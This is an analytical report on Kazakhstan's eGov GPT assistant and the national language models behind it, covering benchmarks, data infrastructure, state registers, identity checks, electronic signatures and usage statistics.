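ISSAI (2026), the Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence at Nazarbayev University, compares a language model to an engine, which can drive a car, a tractor or a minibus. The institute built the language model KazLLM but took no part in building services around it. In this comparison, ChatGPT is a finished vehicle, in which OpenAI combines several models with web search, databases and safety filters. Orda.kz's *Bagdat Musin Explains Why KazLLM Is Not «Kazakhstan's ChatGPT»* reports that Bagdat Mussin, the former digital minister who now chairs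 the board of the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, instead compares models to power stations and the services that use them to kettles. That comparison suits eGov GPT better, because it can draw on several models, as a kettle can draw on several power stations.

NITEC could replace the model behind eGov GPT without changing the interface, though the quality of the answers might change. A test score for AlemLLM is therefore only indirect evidence about eGov GPT, especially since it is not public which requests go to AlemLLM. Products with several models often send easy requests to a small, cheap one and keep the largest for hard cases.

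### KazLLM, AlemLLM and Sherkala

NITEC's *Sovereign computing infrastructure* page lists three national language models. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Parameters | Builder | Starting point | Training text | Use, according to NITEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KazLLM | 70 billion (also an 8-billion version) | ISSAI | Llama 3.1, from the US company Meta | 148 billion tokens in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish | Government services and digital platforms |
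| AlemLLM | 247 billion | Astana Hub, with the Chinese company 01.AI | Not published, probably 01.AI's Yi-Lightning | Not published | Complex analysis, writing and government services |
| Sherkala | 8 billion | Inception and MBZUAI, both in Abu Dhabi | Llama 3.1 | 45.3 billion tokens, of which 19.45 billion are Kazakh | Fast answers on modest local hardware |

ISSAI developed KazLLM between April and December 2024. According to Nazarbayev University, the government asked for the model but did not pay for it. A telecoms company lent ISSAI eight Nvidia servers with 64 graphics processors in total. ISSAI says Meta used more than 16,000 for Llama, but ISSAI could work with far fewer because it started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already trained. In December 2024 the university gave Astana Hub, a state-backed technology park, a non-exclusive licence to KazLLM. Nobody then asked ISSAI to develop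 the model further, and in February 2026 the institute did not know how anyone was using it in practice.

Sherkala is a national model mainly because it serves Kazakh speakers. Its developers trained it on Condor Galaxy, a supercomputer that the Emirati group G42 built with the American chip company Cerebras, according to Middle East AI News' *Inception & MBZUAI unveil Kazakh LLM*. It has 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics processor, which would suit an agency that needs to run a simple tool on its own premises.

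AlemLLM is the largest of the three, and its origin is the hardest to establish. Astana Hub describes it as a "mixture of experts" in its model card, the fact sheet that developers publish with a model. A mixture-of-experts network contains many blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts are not AI agents, and they don't correspond to subjects such as tax or schools. AlemLLM uses 22 billion of its 247 billion parameters for each token, about 9 per cent, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. All 247 billion still have to be in memory. At two bytes each, the format given in the card, they take up almost 500 gigabytes, and the start-up instructions spread the model over eight graphics processors.

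Astana Hub writes that it "customized" the model with technical support from 01.AI, but does not name the original model. El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) reported that developers created it on the "YuAI Lightning platform" during a visit to the country by 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee. The name is probably a garbled reference to Yi-Lightning, which 01.AI had already released. A visit is also much too short to train a model of this size from scratch. The most likely explanation is that AlemLLM is an adapted version of Yi-Lightning.

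The card includes average scores on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic and reading, where 1 is a perfect score. The rows below pair each Kazakh model with the model it is known or likely to be based on.

| Model | Kazakh | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.841 |
| KazLLM (70 billion) | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.855 |
| Yi-Lightning | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.909 |
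| AlemLLM | 0.826 | 0.848 | 0.921 |
| GPT-4o, from OpenAI | 0.776 | 0.808 | 0.862 |

KazLLM scores almost 13 points higher than Llama in Kazakh and about the same in Russian, as expected from extra training on Kazakh text. AlemLLM scores only 1.4 points higher than Yi-Lightning in Kazakh, and it gains about as much in Russian and English. If AlemLLM was built from Yi-Lightning, most of its ability in Kazakh came from 01.AI. Astana Hub may have made the replies more natural or helpful, which was its stated aim, but these tests would mostly not measure that.

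When officials presented AlemLLM in July 2025, Gizzat Baitursynov, who chaired the ministry's AI committee, said that it outperformed ChatGPT and Gemini in Kazakh. The model card supports the claim about ChatGPT, as AlemLLM has a higher Kazakh average than GPT-4o, although it comes first on only two of the six tests. The comparison includes no Gemini model. Astana Hub published these scores for its own model. The rival models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table does not compare AlemLLM with the models of late 2026.

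The government made AlemLLM free to download in August 2025. The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available* reported plans to build it into eGov and e-Otinish, the petition system. Konyashkin's statement about eGov GPT suggests that the eGov plan went ahead.

### Why Kazakh is hard for language models

The main difficulty is a shortage of Kazakh text. Sherkala's developers gathered 19.45 billion Kazakh tokens, while Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, mostly English. *Sherkala-Chat* (2025) explains that they made up for the shortage by adding an equal amount of English, so that the model could apply in Kazakh what it learned from English. They added Russian because people in Kazakhstan use it widely at work and in universities, and Turkish because it is related to Kazakh.

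Kazakh grammar makes the shortage worse. Kazakh builds words by adding suffixes, so *mektep* ("school") becomes *mektepterimizden* ("from our schools"), with separate endings for the plural, "our" and "from". These endings also change to match the vowels of the word, so "from our children", which has the same three endings, is *balalarymyzdan*. Every noun therefore has dozens of forms, and many of them may appear only a few times in a model's training text, or never.

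Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. If the list comes mostly from English text, an English word is often one token, while a long Kazakh word is split into several short fragments. The model then needs more steps to process and produce the same message in Kazakh, and more of its training goes into learning how the fragments fit together. Sherkala's developers enlarged Llama's list by 25 per cent to keep more Kazakh words and endings whole.

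A single word can mix Russian and Kazakh. Someone who needs a certificate may write *справканы*, the Russian noun *справка* with a Kazakh ending that marks it as the object of the sentence. Kazakh also has nine Cyrillic letters that Russian lacks, and people with a Russian keyboard often replace them with the nearest Russian letter. Speakers understand such messages easily, but a model trained mainly on books and official documents will have few of them in its training data. Laws and news articles are the easiest Kazakh texts to collect, but they are probably the least like what people type into a chat.

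### From KazMMLU to the OpenAI benchmark

Until 2025, developers tested models in Kazakh largely with questions translated from English. For *KazMMLU*, Togmanov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) instead gathered 23,000 multiple-choice questions, 10,969 in Kazakh and 12,031 in Russian, from Kazakhstan's own exams, textbooks and professional certification materials. They collected most of them automatically from websites, and two annotators fluent in both languages checked them and removed the faulty ones.

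The researchers tested 26 models on the questions. GPT-4o answered 75.7 per cent correctly, DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, 75.6 per cent, and the large version of Llama 3.1 55.2 per cent. Blind guessing would give 20 to 25 per cent. On school subjects, which have questions in both languages, models generally scored slightly higher in Russian. The best Kazakh score was GPT-4o's 76.9 per cent and the best Russian score was DeepSeek's 81.8 per cent. The gap may come partly from the questions, since the Kazakh and Russian sets differ in size and cannot be exact translations of each other.

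The small version of KazLLM scored 40.1 per cent on KazMMLU, between the two versions of Llama of the same size, which scored 38.0 and 41.6. This is compatible with the 13-point gain in Astana Hub's table, which is for the large version of KazLLM. More than half of KazMMLU is in Russian, in which even the large version gained nothing. Many of the questions also test knowledge of Kazakhstan, which a model doesn't necessarily gain by getting better at reading Kazakh.

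For public services, the biggest gap in KazMMLU is in its coverage of law. All the university-level questions, including those on law, are in Russian, because these subjects are taught mostly in Russian. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model that knows a legal rule in Russian can also explain it to someone who asks in Kazakh.

KazMMLU is now mostly of historical interest because developers have replaced all the leading models it tested. A newer result comes from a set of tests that OpenAI and Qazaq Tili, an international society for the Kazakh language, wrote directly in Kazakh. The tests cover comprehension, grammar, natural phrasing, proverbs, translation and safety. One part has 500 questions on Kazakh history, traditions and culture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 35.92 per cent on that part, according to Qazinform's *AI trained in Kazakh language and culture to help preserve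 historical heritage* (2026).

The score of 35.92 per cent is less than half of GPT-4o's score on KazMMLU. This doesn't mean that models have become worse at Kazakh, because the new questions may be much harder, and if they are not multiple-choice, a model gains nothing by guessing. Since 35.92 per cent of 500 questions is 179.6, the project probably averaged several runs or gave partial credit.

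A low score on traditions matters little to someone replacing an identity card. The comprehension and grammar tests are much closer to what eGov GPT does, but Qazinform reports no scores for them, and no scores for AlemLLM on any part of the benchmark. The project plans to give academics access to the benchmark, and they could then test the national models on the same questions.

The project has also collected 14 billion tokens of Kazakh text so far, including law, medicine and economics, as Omirgazy reports in *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (2026). It also has 12,000 hours of recorded speech, and Qazinform reports that speech recognition adapted to Kazakh now reaches 98 per cent accuracy. That would be excellent for the voice service in the new digital offices. However, the project removed background noise from its recordings, so recognition may be less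 accurate in a busy service centre at midday.

### The supercomputers and the rule on foreign servers

Kazakhstan runs its national AI services on two supercomputers. According to NITEC, Alem.Cloud has a speed of 20.48 petaflops, or about 20 quadrillion calculations a second, and ranks 104th in the world on the TOP500 list. Al-Farabium reaches 17.93 petaflops and ranks 122nd. NITEC's front page lists higher ranks, 86th and 103rd, which are probably from an earlier edition of the list. If so, both machines dropped almost twenty places between editions because other countries installed faster ones.

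The ranking is only a rough guide to how many people the machines can serve, because it is based on a test of high-precision arithmetic and language models work with less precise numbers. A large training job could also leave fewer processors for the assistant, since NITEC lists training language models, running AI agents and providing government services among Alem.Cloud's tasks. ISSAI seems to regard capacity as scarce, as it suggested opening KazLLM to the public on the new machines only if more important services left room.

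In its October announcement about the self-service centre, GOV.KZ wrote that the "alem.gpt" assistant there uses models running on Alem.Cloud, but did not name them. They could include AlemLLM, but Alem.Cloud can also run foreign models whose developers allow downloads.

The machines also make it easier for government employees to follow the rule against AI models that process data on servers abroad. Birbayeva reports that Konyashkin, when describing the rule, said officials could now safely use AI on official correspondence, for example to summarise letters and prepare reports. He did not cite the law or order behind the rule. As he described it, the rule depends on where the computer is, not where the model was made, so an official could use a Chinese or American model on Alem.Cloud but not a Kazakh model on a rented server in Frankfurt.

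In 2025 Madiyev said that people would be able to use state assistants on eGov and in ChatGPT, according to Astana Hub, and the December 2025 platform slides include a version of eGov AI built into GPT. Anything a user types into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, presumably on servers outside Kazakhstan. A civil servant is therefore not allowed to paste a citizen's letter into ChatGPT, but the citizen could describe the same problem to a state assistant there.

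This is less contradictory than it sounds. People may choose to share their own information with a foreign company, but an official who shares it makes that choice for them. A question such as "Which documents do I need for a school transfer?" also reveals very little. The arrangement would be harder to defend if the ChatGPT version could retrieve state records or submit applications, but there is no public evidence that it can. Protecting those records is a separate issue from choosing a model.

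### The debate over national models

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked about demand at a government meeting on 10 February 2026. Madiyev told him that more than 600,000 people used Kazakh language models, and Tokayev asked about ChatGPT. The answer was about 13 per cent. Tokayev replied that this needed clarifying, according to Astakhov's *«We Need to Check That»*. El.kz's *Tokayev calls for rapid domestic AI development* (2026) took the figure to mean 13 per cent of the population, or roughly 2.6 million people.

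The figure of 600,000 users also needs clarifying. El.kz attributes all of them to KazLLM, but four days later KazLLM's builder said it had no information about the model's current deployment. People don't open a language model as they would an app, so the ministry may have counted everyone who used a service that includes a Kazakh model. That count would measure the reach of the services but would not show that anyone preferred the model.

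The strongest argument for national models is about data. *Kazakhstan's LLM* (El.kz, 2026) argues that if the model runs in Kazakhstan, citizens' requests stay under Kazakhstan's laws and help to improve a Kazakh system. But this is mostly an argument for domestic computers, because a foreign model downloaded and run on Alem.Cloud would keep the data in the country just as well.

The argument from language has better support, since KazLLM shows that extra training can greatly improve a model's Kazakh. El.kz adds that a model trained on Kazakhstan's laws is less likely to confuse them with another country's. This is plausible, but a locally trained model can still get local facts wrong. Orda.kz reported that Oylan, a Kazakh AI assistant, named the poet Abai as the author of *The Path of Abai*, a famous novel about him by Mukhtar Auezov. A public-service assistant also does not have to know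 the law from memory. It can look up the current procedure in a database and use the model to explain it. ISSAI recommends this kind of check to guard against invented answers.

Running its own models also makes Kazakhstan less dependent on foreign AI companies. El.kz warns that these companies lose billions and may one day raise prices, neglect small languages or cut off access for political reasons. A government that relies on a paid foreign service does run this risk. If that happened, Kazakhstan would still have KazLLM and AlemLLM, because nobody can withdraw a model that is already on its computers. But better versions depend on chips and on new base models, which have so far come from Meta and 01.AI. Both supercomputers use Nvidia's H200, and the United States restricts exports of its most advanced processors.

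Cost is the main argument against Kazakhstan building its own models. ISSAI says that Singapore committed about US$52 million to SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages. No comparable total is public for Kazakhstan's models, and the first version is only part of the expense. ISSAI estimates that new models appear roughly every six months, while Kazakhstan spends only about 0.2 per cent of its GDP on research and development. Oylan's answers to users described Joe Biden as the current president of the United States after he had left office, apparently because its developers had not updated its data since 2024.

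Foreign models are also improving in Kazakh, partly with Kazakhstan's help. The Qazaq Tili project aims to make ChatGPT better at Kazakh, and it collects the text that national models lack. If the project succeeds, AlemLLM will have to compete with a stronger ChatGPT. Kazakh developers' models could also benefit if they can use the same text, but it is unclear from published accounts who will have access to it.

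The case for running models inside Kazakhstan is strong, but the case for building a separate national model for public services is much weaker. Work on Kazakh text, tests and training methods is easier to justify, because developers can apply it to the next base model. It also builds expertise, one of ISSAI's main goals for KazLLM. That work was continuing in May 2026, when ISSAI and four other research organisations held a workshop as part of a project to create a language model for Kazakh. Researchers there presented projects including a system for answering legal queries, as Mikhailova reports in *ИИ-решения для казахского языка* (2026) ("AI solutions for the Kazakh language").

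eGov GPT can use several models, so NITEC doesn't have to settle the debate in advance. It could run AlemLLM and the best downloadable foreign models on Alem.Cloud, test them on the same real requests in Kazakh, Russian and a mixture of the two, and keep whichever makes the fewest mistakes.

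## Connections to state databases, identity checks and signatures

A language model cannot know by itself where a particular user lives or which school their child attends. The state keeps those facts in registers, its official databases of people, addresses, property and so on. A model can't change the registers by itself either, and someone who registers a new address has received the service only when the entry changes. A certificate is little more than a copy of an entry. The Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan (2026) defines a digital document as information that a system generates from national registers at the time of the request. An assistant without access to the registers could write a convincing certificate of address, but the certificate would be worthless.

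The Code also requires officials to rely on the registers. Each national register is a "single source of reliable information", and a state body may not ask someone for a document if a register already contains the data. President Tokayev signed the Code on 9 January 2026 and it took effect six months after publication, so these rules are about as new as eGov GPT.

According to Mun's slides, Kazakhstan has more than 300 state databases. About 120 of them, or roughly 40 per cent, are connected to the National AI Platform, so an agent built there needs another way to access the rest.

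### One data request, step by step

The existing service for linking a phone number to an eGov account follows the usual steps. A person enters the number on the portal and receives a one-time password by text message, which shows that they have the phone. They then sign the request electronically. According to gov.kz's *Registration of a Subscriber Number in the Mobile Citizens Database*, the agency fetches the details of their identity document from state systems through the e-government gateway, so they don't have to upload a scan.

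The gateway passes messages between state systems and has been running since 2009, according to NITEC's *E-Gov Gateway*. It saves a great many separate connections. If each of 300 databases had a direct link to every other, developers would have to build and maintain 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 links. With a gateway in the middle, each database needs only one. (Most pairs have no reason to exchange data, so the real saving is smaller.)

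An address lookup for a school transfer would probably take the same path. Officials have not described the route eGov GPT uses, so this description is based on the general rules.

The ordinary software that holds the form should send the request, not the language model. If the software identifies itself as the school transfer service, the gateway can limit it to the few records that a transfer requires. A general assistant using its own identity might need permission to read everything that any of its 50 services uses, so a mistake could expose far more records.

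The right to request data depends on two checks. The first takes place when developers connect a system to the gateway, where they have to follow integration rules that the ministry approves in consultation with the cybersecurity authority and the National Security Committee. The second concerns the person using the chat. A report by the International Telecommunication Union on digital government in neighbouring countries distinguishes authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what that person may see. A face check can authenticate a mother, but she may see a child's record only if a register lists her as the parent. Users can type any name into a chat, so the software has to take their identity from the login and never from the conversation.

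The database normally returns a few values, such as a street, a building and a registration date, which the software copies into the form. Under the Code, the system that requests a citizen's data must also send a record of the request to the citizen's personal account.

Developers use Smart Bridge earlier, when they set up a connection. It opened in December 2019 as a catalogue of ready-made connections to state systems, which NITEC's *Smart Bridge* calls a "digital service showcase". According to gov.kz, the government had planned 196 integrations between departmental systems for 2019 and another 39 for 2020, and wanted Smart Bridge to speed them up. NITEC now presents it mainly as a link between the state and business. For example, a bank that processes mortgages online can find the connection it needs there. The bank's requests then pass through an external gateway, a part of the main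 gateway that separates the government's network from outside systems. eGov GPT is a state system, so its requests probably use only the main gateway.

### When a register is wrong or offline

A wrong entry in a state register looks the same as a correct one when it is retrieved. If a clerk typed a girl's year of birth as 2019 instead of 2020, an assistant may wrongly tell her parents that she is old enough for school. Because officials are supposed to take the date from the register, the mistake spreads to every service that needs her age, and showing the birth certificate may not help.

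Under the Code, the register's owner is responsible for the quality of the data, so the team behind the chat can't simply correct the entry. The assistant can show the parents the date, name the register it came from and help them ask the owner for a correction. Once the owner fixes the date, it will be right for every service the mistake affected.

If the disability register is down, carelessly written software may treat the missing reply as "no record found" and tell a father applying for a benefit for a child with a disability that the child doesn't qualify. The software has to distinguish a missing reply from a missing record, save the draft and try again later. Each application also needs its own number, so that a second attempt doesn't reach the agency as a second application. The Code requires owners to keep backups and restore data after a failure, but it sets no deadline for this.

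The gateway can also become overloaded. Madiyev reported in August 2026 that a new gateway with 2.5 times the capacity had gone into operation, according to primeminister.kz. More than 19 billion transactions had passed through the gateway in a year, an average of about 600 a second, and the load was growing by 25 per cent a year. At that rate, the load would grow 2.5-fold in about four years. AI assistants could shorten that time, because an assistant that looks up records just to understand a question adds to the load even if the user never applies for anything.

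### QazTech and the end of separate systems

A gateway lets separate systems exchange data but doesn't merge them. Kazakhstan's ministries built their own systems over many years, and the Government of Kazakhstan's *Implementation of the President's Instructions* lists duplicated functions, redundant systems and inefficient spending among the problems the government wanted to end. With each additional system, an assistant's developers have another set of forms and data formats to support.

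QazTech is a government cloud platform on which agencies build and run their systems from common parts, and it has six modules, according to eGov.kz. Two are especially useful for an assistant. The identity module gives services a common way to recognise users, and the integration bus lets systems exchange messages through a shared channel. If two agencies use both modules, a developer can connect the second agency's service in much the same way as the first.

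A presidential decree of 10 December 2025 imposed the moratorium on new systems outside QazTech and applied it to quasi-state companies too, according to kt.kz's *Kazakhstan to suspend creation of new info systems by government agencies* (2025). A commission under the president must separately consider any project that can't run on QazTech. The presidential administration supervises the ban, according to Fayzulina's *Toqayev Approved New Digitalization Rules*.

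According to eGov.kz, QazTech launched on 27 June 2024, while Madiyev told the August meeting that the transition to it began on 1 April 2026. The later date is probably when agencies in general had to start working on the existing platform.

By August, according to Madiyev, all government agencies were working with QazTech. The headline on primeminister.kz described all state bodies as "transferred" to it, but the system counts show that much of the move was still ahead. The plan for 2026 covered 39 systems. Work on 36 was near completion and 10 were fully running, while agencies were moving or developing another 25 outside the plan. Since 36 and 10 add up to more than 39, at least seven systems must be in both groups if all of them belong to the plan. If only fully running systems count as moved, about a quarter of the systems planned for the year had moved.

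On 6 October Madiyev said that the year's plan was 92 per cent complete, Astana TV reported. Since 36 is 92 per cent of 39, this may be the August count again, with "near completion" now called complete, or the same 36 systems may have finished moving since then. A new count of fully running systems would show which is right.

Claims about speed have also changed. In April the Government of Kazakhstan said in a review that QazTech had cut development time from several years to between 6 and 18 months. In August Madiyev said it took "weeks and months", partly because developers had begun "vibe-coding", or telling an AI model in plain words what software to write. Both claims could be true if the weeks refer to small services and the months to whole systems.

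The eGov portal is probably the largest system to move to QazTech so far. Abuova reports that the government built eGov 3.0 on the platform because the old portal had reached its technical limits. Such a move can make a service faster and easier to connect, but it doesn't correct errors in the records, such as a wrong date of birth.

### What first-grade enrolment does not test

Madiyev said that digital services had practically stopped failing after they moved to QazTech. He gave the example of first-grade enrolment, which had received 365,000 applications without a failure by its second month. Enrolment is a reasonable test of capacity because families all over the country apply in the same season. That is an average of roughly 6,000 to 12,000 applications a day. Madiyev did not give the number for the busiest hour, which would be more informative.

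"Without a single failure" presumably means that the service stayed available. Madiyev did not say how many applications schools rejected or parents had to correct. In 2026 parents applied on OQU, the national education platform, as eGov.kz's *Portal's news* (2026) had announced. The record also provides little evidence about eGov GPT, because parents used an online application service rather than a chat.

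OQU, a platform run by Kazakhtelecom, grew out of the national education database, which has about 70 links to other state systems, according to Kiselyov (2026) in *Дети по тарифу* ("Children at a Tariff"), an investigation for *Vremya*. Kiselyov found that the platform was due to be in full operation in December 2025, but that its security test was planned for May 2029. The law requires such systems to pass the test first. A certificate from 2022 covers the database as it was before developers began rewriting it. When Kiselyov asked about the dates, Kazakhtelecom referred to the schedule of its development programme without giving any.

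### Smart Data Ukimet

The state also combines data from different agencies' registers for analysis in Smart Data Ukimet, a central store (or "data lake") that converts the data to one standard. It started as a pilot in May 2025. According to ITU's *Smart Data Ukimet*, the system's main purpose is to help the country's leaders follow key indicators and identify risks. By August 2026 it drew on 125 state databases, and Mun's slides list 90 cases in which it supports decisions.

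According to the slides, the system also depersonalises data with SHA-384, a hash function that turns an identification number into a long, random-looking string. The same number always gives the same string, so an analyst can tell that the same person appears in the employment and housing data without seeing who that person is.

A pool like this is useful for questions such as how many families in a region have three children and no earner. It is the wrong source for a single application, even if the data arrive almost immediately. Suppose a woman loses her job on Monday and starts a new one on Thursday. If the pool has not yet received the second change, it still lists her as unemployed. This hardly matters in a regional total, but an assistant that used the pool to apply for an unemployment payment would be making a false claim in her name. The assistant needs her current entry in the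 employment register when she applies.

In practice the state also uses pooled data to find individual people. ITU's *Proactive public services* gives the example of a mother who receives a text message within an hour of giving birth, with congratulations and three services. To send that message, the system must link the birth to a real person, not only to a hash. According to Mun's slides, the state has 45 proactive services and has provided them 8.7 million times, including about 481,000 payments after the loss of a job. Using pooled data this way is sensible as long as the data is used only to identify people who might qualify, and a live record confirms whether they do before anyone is paid or refused.

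AI agents may not always follow this division. More than 120 databases are connected to the National AI Platform, and 125 feed Smart Data Ukimet. The similarity could be a coincidence, or the platform may get much of its data from that data lake. The lake would be fine for an agent that writes regional reports, but an agent that handles applications would need a direct connection to the registers.

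### Biometric checks, Digital ID and electronic signatures

Before a system uses someone's records or submits an application, it has to verify the person's identity and consent. People in Kazakhstan can provide these in several ways, which differ in what they prove.

| Method | How it works | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | The system sends a code to a registered phone | The user has the phone | Whose hands the phone is in |
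| Biometric check | Software compares the user's face with stored data | The right person is in front of the camera | Which text the person approved |
| Digital ID | The user opens an account with an identity document, which a moderator checks | The account belongs to the holder of the document | Whether the holder agrees to a particular action |
| Electronic signature | A private key signs the exact text | The key's owner approved this text, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the owner read it |

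To open a Digital ID account, the user uploads an identity document and waits up to one business day for moderation. The site may read the document's text automatically, but the user has to check it and enter any special Kazakh letters that it missed, according to gov4c.kz. The Code makes the individual identification number each person's unique identifier. This avoids the errors that could occur if systems matched people by name and a surname had Қ in one database and К in another.

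An electronic signature uses a pair of keys. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the document and uses the private key to turn it into a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. If someone changes even one letter of the document afterwards, the check fails. The Code gives a valid electronic signature the same force as a handwritten one. NITEC, the state's operator, is also the national certification authority and issues the certificates that link keys to people.

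According to Mun, the state issued 26 million signatures in 2025, more than the country's population. The Code allows one person to hold several certificates, and many people presumably received more than one during the year.

The Code classes the biometric check in Mun's school example as "digital verification", which is not the electronic signature that the portal asks for and does not guarantee that the content stays the same. It may still be enough for many services, because a person who authenticates properly when applying for a state service has legally expressed the wish to receive it. But if a parent later disputes which school they chose, a signed application can settle the question. A successful face check shows only that the parent was there, so the system would also need a reliable record of what was on the screen.

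The Code also limits what an assistant may do with a signature. Nobody may use another person's private key. Software must let the signer review the document and may create the signature only after the signer explicitly confirms it. A state system can have its own signature and apply it automatically, but only to routine documents that don't express an intention to create, change or end civil rights and obligations. An assistant could therefore issue routine certificates automatically with a state system's signature, but it could not add a parent's signature to an application without the parent's explicit confirmation.

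### Confirmation before submission

The assistant may choose the wrong child or misunderstand the whole request, but no agency receives anything until the user confirms, so the user can still correct the draft without consequences. This check works regardless of how the mistake happened. Developers don't have to foresee every way a model can misread a sentence, as long as the user can see the result and knows what they wanted.

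The confirmation step protects users only if they read the draft, and they have little reason to when the assistant is usually right. Suppose that 98 per cent of drafts are correct. A user would then see one faulty draft in 50, and after a dozen good ones most people will confirm without reading. If users catch half of the faulty drafts, 1 per cent of all applications go out wrong. If they have stopped reading and catch only a tenth, 1.8 per cent do. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements of eGov GPT. Even then, the better assistant is much safer than a poor one with attentive users, but the confirmation step adds very little once people stop reading.

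Biometric checks may make this worse, because people already look at their phones to unlock them many times a day, and a face check takes about a second, much less time than reading a form. The Code requires that users have an opportunity to review a document before signing it, and a user who scrolls past the text without reading it has had that opportunity.

A face check when a parent opens the chat doesn't show that the parent agreed to an application submitted later in the conversation. Each submission needs its own confirmation. Simple lookups could go without one, because people who are asked to confirm too often would start approving automatically.

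The screen can also show where each value came from, so that a parent knows to check a school the assistant picked from a vague sentence more closely than a name from a register. For the most important choices, the assistant could ask the user to choose instead of confirming. For example, it could show both sons' names and have the parent tap one, which takes no longer than pressing "confirm" and is much harder to do without looking.

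## Launch, coverage and use

eGov GPT opened to the public in April 2026. Officials have given only the month. On 13 April eGov.kz still described AlemGPT as being in testing, so if both names refer to the same system, the launch was probably in the second half of April.

A ministry release from March, *Digital Services Development and Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Discussed in Karaganda Region* (2026), reports that more than 20 public services launched on "Alem.GPT" in 2025 and that the plan for 2026 was 50. The services launched in 2025 were presumably open only to testers, since Madiyev still described the platform as in testing in January. The assistant had 50 services by 11 August, so the ministry met its target more than four months early. Bektenov then told the ministry to reach 150 by the end of December.

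| When | Who | Services | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI ministry, on AlemGPT | More than 20 launched in 2025, 50 planned for 2026 | Not given |
| Early spring | Mun, on AlemGPT | 35 | Not given |
| 11 August | Madiyev | 50 | About 30% of citizens' requests, with 70% planned by year-end |
| 6 October | Madiyev | 51 | 80% of total traffic for the planned 150 |
| 30 November | Ahn | About 50 | Not given |

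Growth nearly stopped after August. On 6 October, when Madiyev gave the figure of 51, Bektenov told the ministry to speed up its work on public services in general, according to a government release that Nomad (2026) reprinted. No newer official count is known. To reach 150, the ministry had to add 99 services in the last twelve weeks of the year, after adding about 30 in the first seven months. It will probably miss the target, since there was no sign of a large release by the end of November. It could still add many services at once, especially if many of them are similar certificates.

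Birbayeva reports a plan for "another 150" services, which would make 200 in total. This is probably a mistake, because Bektenov's order and Madiyev's October statement both treat 150 as the total.

Madiyev also gave two later targets, Astana TV reported. By 2028, 40 per cent of all services are to be AI-based, and by 2029 the time needed to get a service is to halve. Forty per cent of the catalogue would be about 520 services. He did not define an AI-based service or give the current average time, so it will be hard to tell whether the government has met either target.

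### What the shares of demand mean

The fifty services available in the chat are about 4 per cent of a catalogue of 1,300, but officials say they account for about 30 per cent of requests. This is possible because people need a few services often and most rarely. The 30 per cent includes requests made through every channel, including the portal, the app and the service centres. If a million people get a certificate from the ordinary menu, their requests count towards the share as long as the certificate is also available in the chat. The 70 per cent target also measures what people could do in the chat, so the government could meet it even if the number of users did not grow.

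On 26 August Konyashkin said that the ten most popular services account for 79–80 per cent of "all traffic from our citizens". The 50 services in the chat can't account for only 30 per cent of the same total if they include those ten. In Birbayeva's article, his remark comes directly after figures on visits to Public Service Centres, so he may have meant traffic at the centres. Madiyev's October figure of 80 per cent of "total traffic" for 150 services must also have a different basis from Konyashkin's.

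Madiyev's figures imply that demand is surprisingly evenly spread. If 50 services make up 30 per cent of requests, each accounts for 0.6 per cent on average. The next 100 would need to average 0.4 per cent each to bring the total to 70 per cent, or 0.5 per cent each to bring it to 80. The 150th most popular service would then not be far behind the 50th, which is unusual for any catalogue. The ministry says it started with the 50 most popular services, but it may have chosen popular ones that were easy to put into a chat. A list of the services with the number of requests for each would show whether it did.

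### How much people use it

Two government releases about the same August meeting differ on whether the figure of 150,000 refers to uses or users. According to primeminister.kz's account of Madiyev's report, citizens had used the assistant more than 150,000 times, but according to the release on Bektenov's instructions, more than 150,000 citizens had used it. The first version is more likely, since Abuova and Pokidaev both report uses rather than users. The number of users would then be smaller, because some people must have opened the chat more than once.

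eGov GPT's 150,000 uses by 11 August average between 1,100 and 1,500 a day, depending on the launch date. The older assistant, eGov AI, answered more than two million requests in the first quarter of 2026, or about 22,000 a day, according to the government's April review. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a question to eGov AI is a smaller task than an application, and one use of eGov GPT may include several questions. Even so, the new assistant was much less busy than the old one.

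The chat delivers a tiny share of online public services. GOV.KZ's *2025 results* gives more than 51.5 million services received online in 2025, almost half of them through eGov Mobile, which had 6.4 million active users a month. (The portal's anniversary article gave 54 million for the app alone, but the Karaganda release gives the same figure for public services in general, so the anniversary article probably misattributed the total to the app.) At the 2025 rate, people receive about 17 million services online in four months. The 20,000 or so delivered through eGov GPT by August are about 0.1 per cent of that.

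Calculating the assistant's success rate would require the number of people who tried to get a service and the number who got it, which the counts of 150,000 uses and 20,000 deliveries don't provide. The deliveries equal about 13 per cent of the uses, but many users may only have asked a question or tried the chat out of curiosity, and some may have been waiting for an agency's decision. The two counts may also cover different periods, because Birbayeva dates the 20,000 only to an "earlier announcement".

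Low use in the first four months is not very damaging for a new product with 50 services. It may be partly because people have other easy ways to get public services. By March, according to the Karaganda release, more than 25,000 people had replaced a driving licence "in two clicks" in eGov Mobile, which is more than the chat later delivered across its 50 services. Public services are also available on 56 outside platforms, and Konyashkin has said the government put some into banking apps because citizens already use them. A chat adds little in these apps, because a person renewing a licence usually knows which service they need.

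### The new service offices

The government is also bringing the assistant to people in person by converting Public Service Centres into what it calls AI offices or digital offices. Kupbayeva's *Public Service Centers in Kazakhstan will change how they operate* describes a plan with areas for self-service (70 per cent) and for help from staff (20 per cent), as well as a training zone where people learn to use eGov. Consultants help visitors in the self-service area. Madiyev hoped visitors would get into the habit of using online services and eventually stop coming to the centres.

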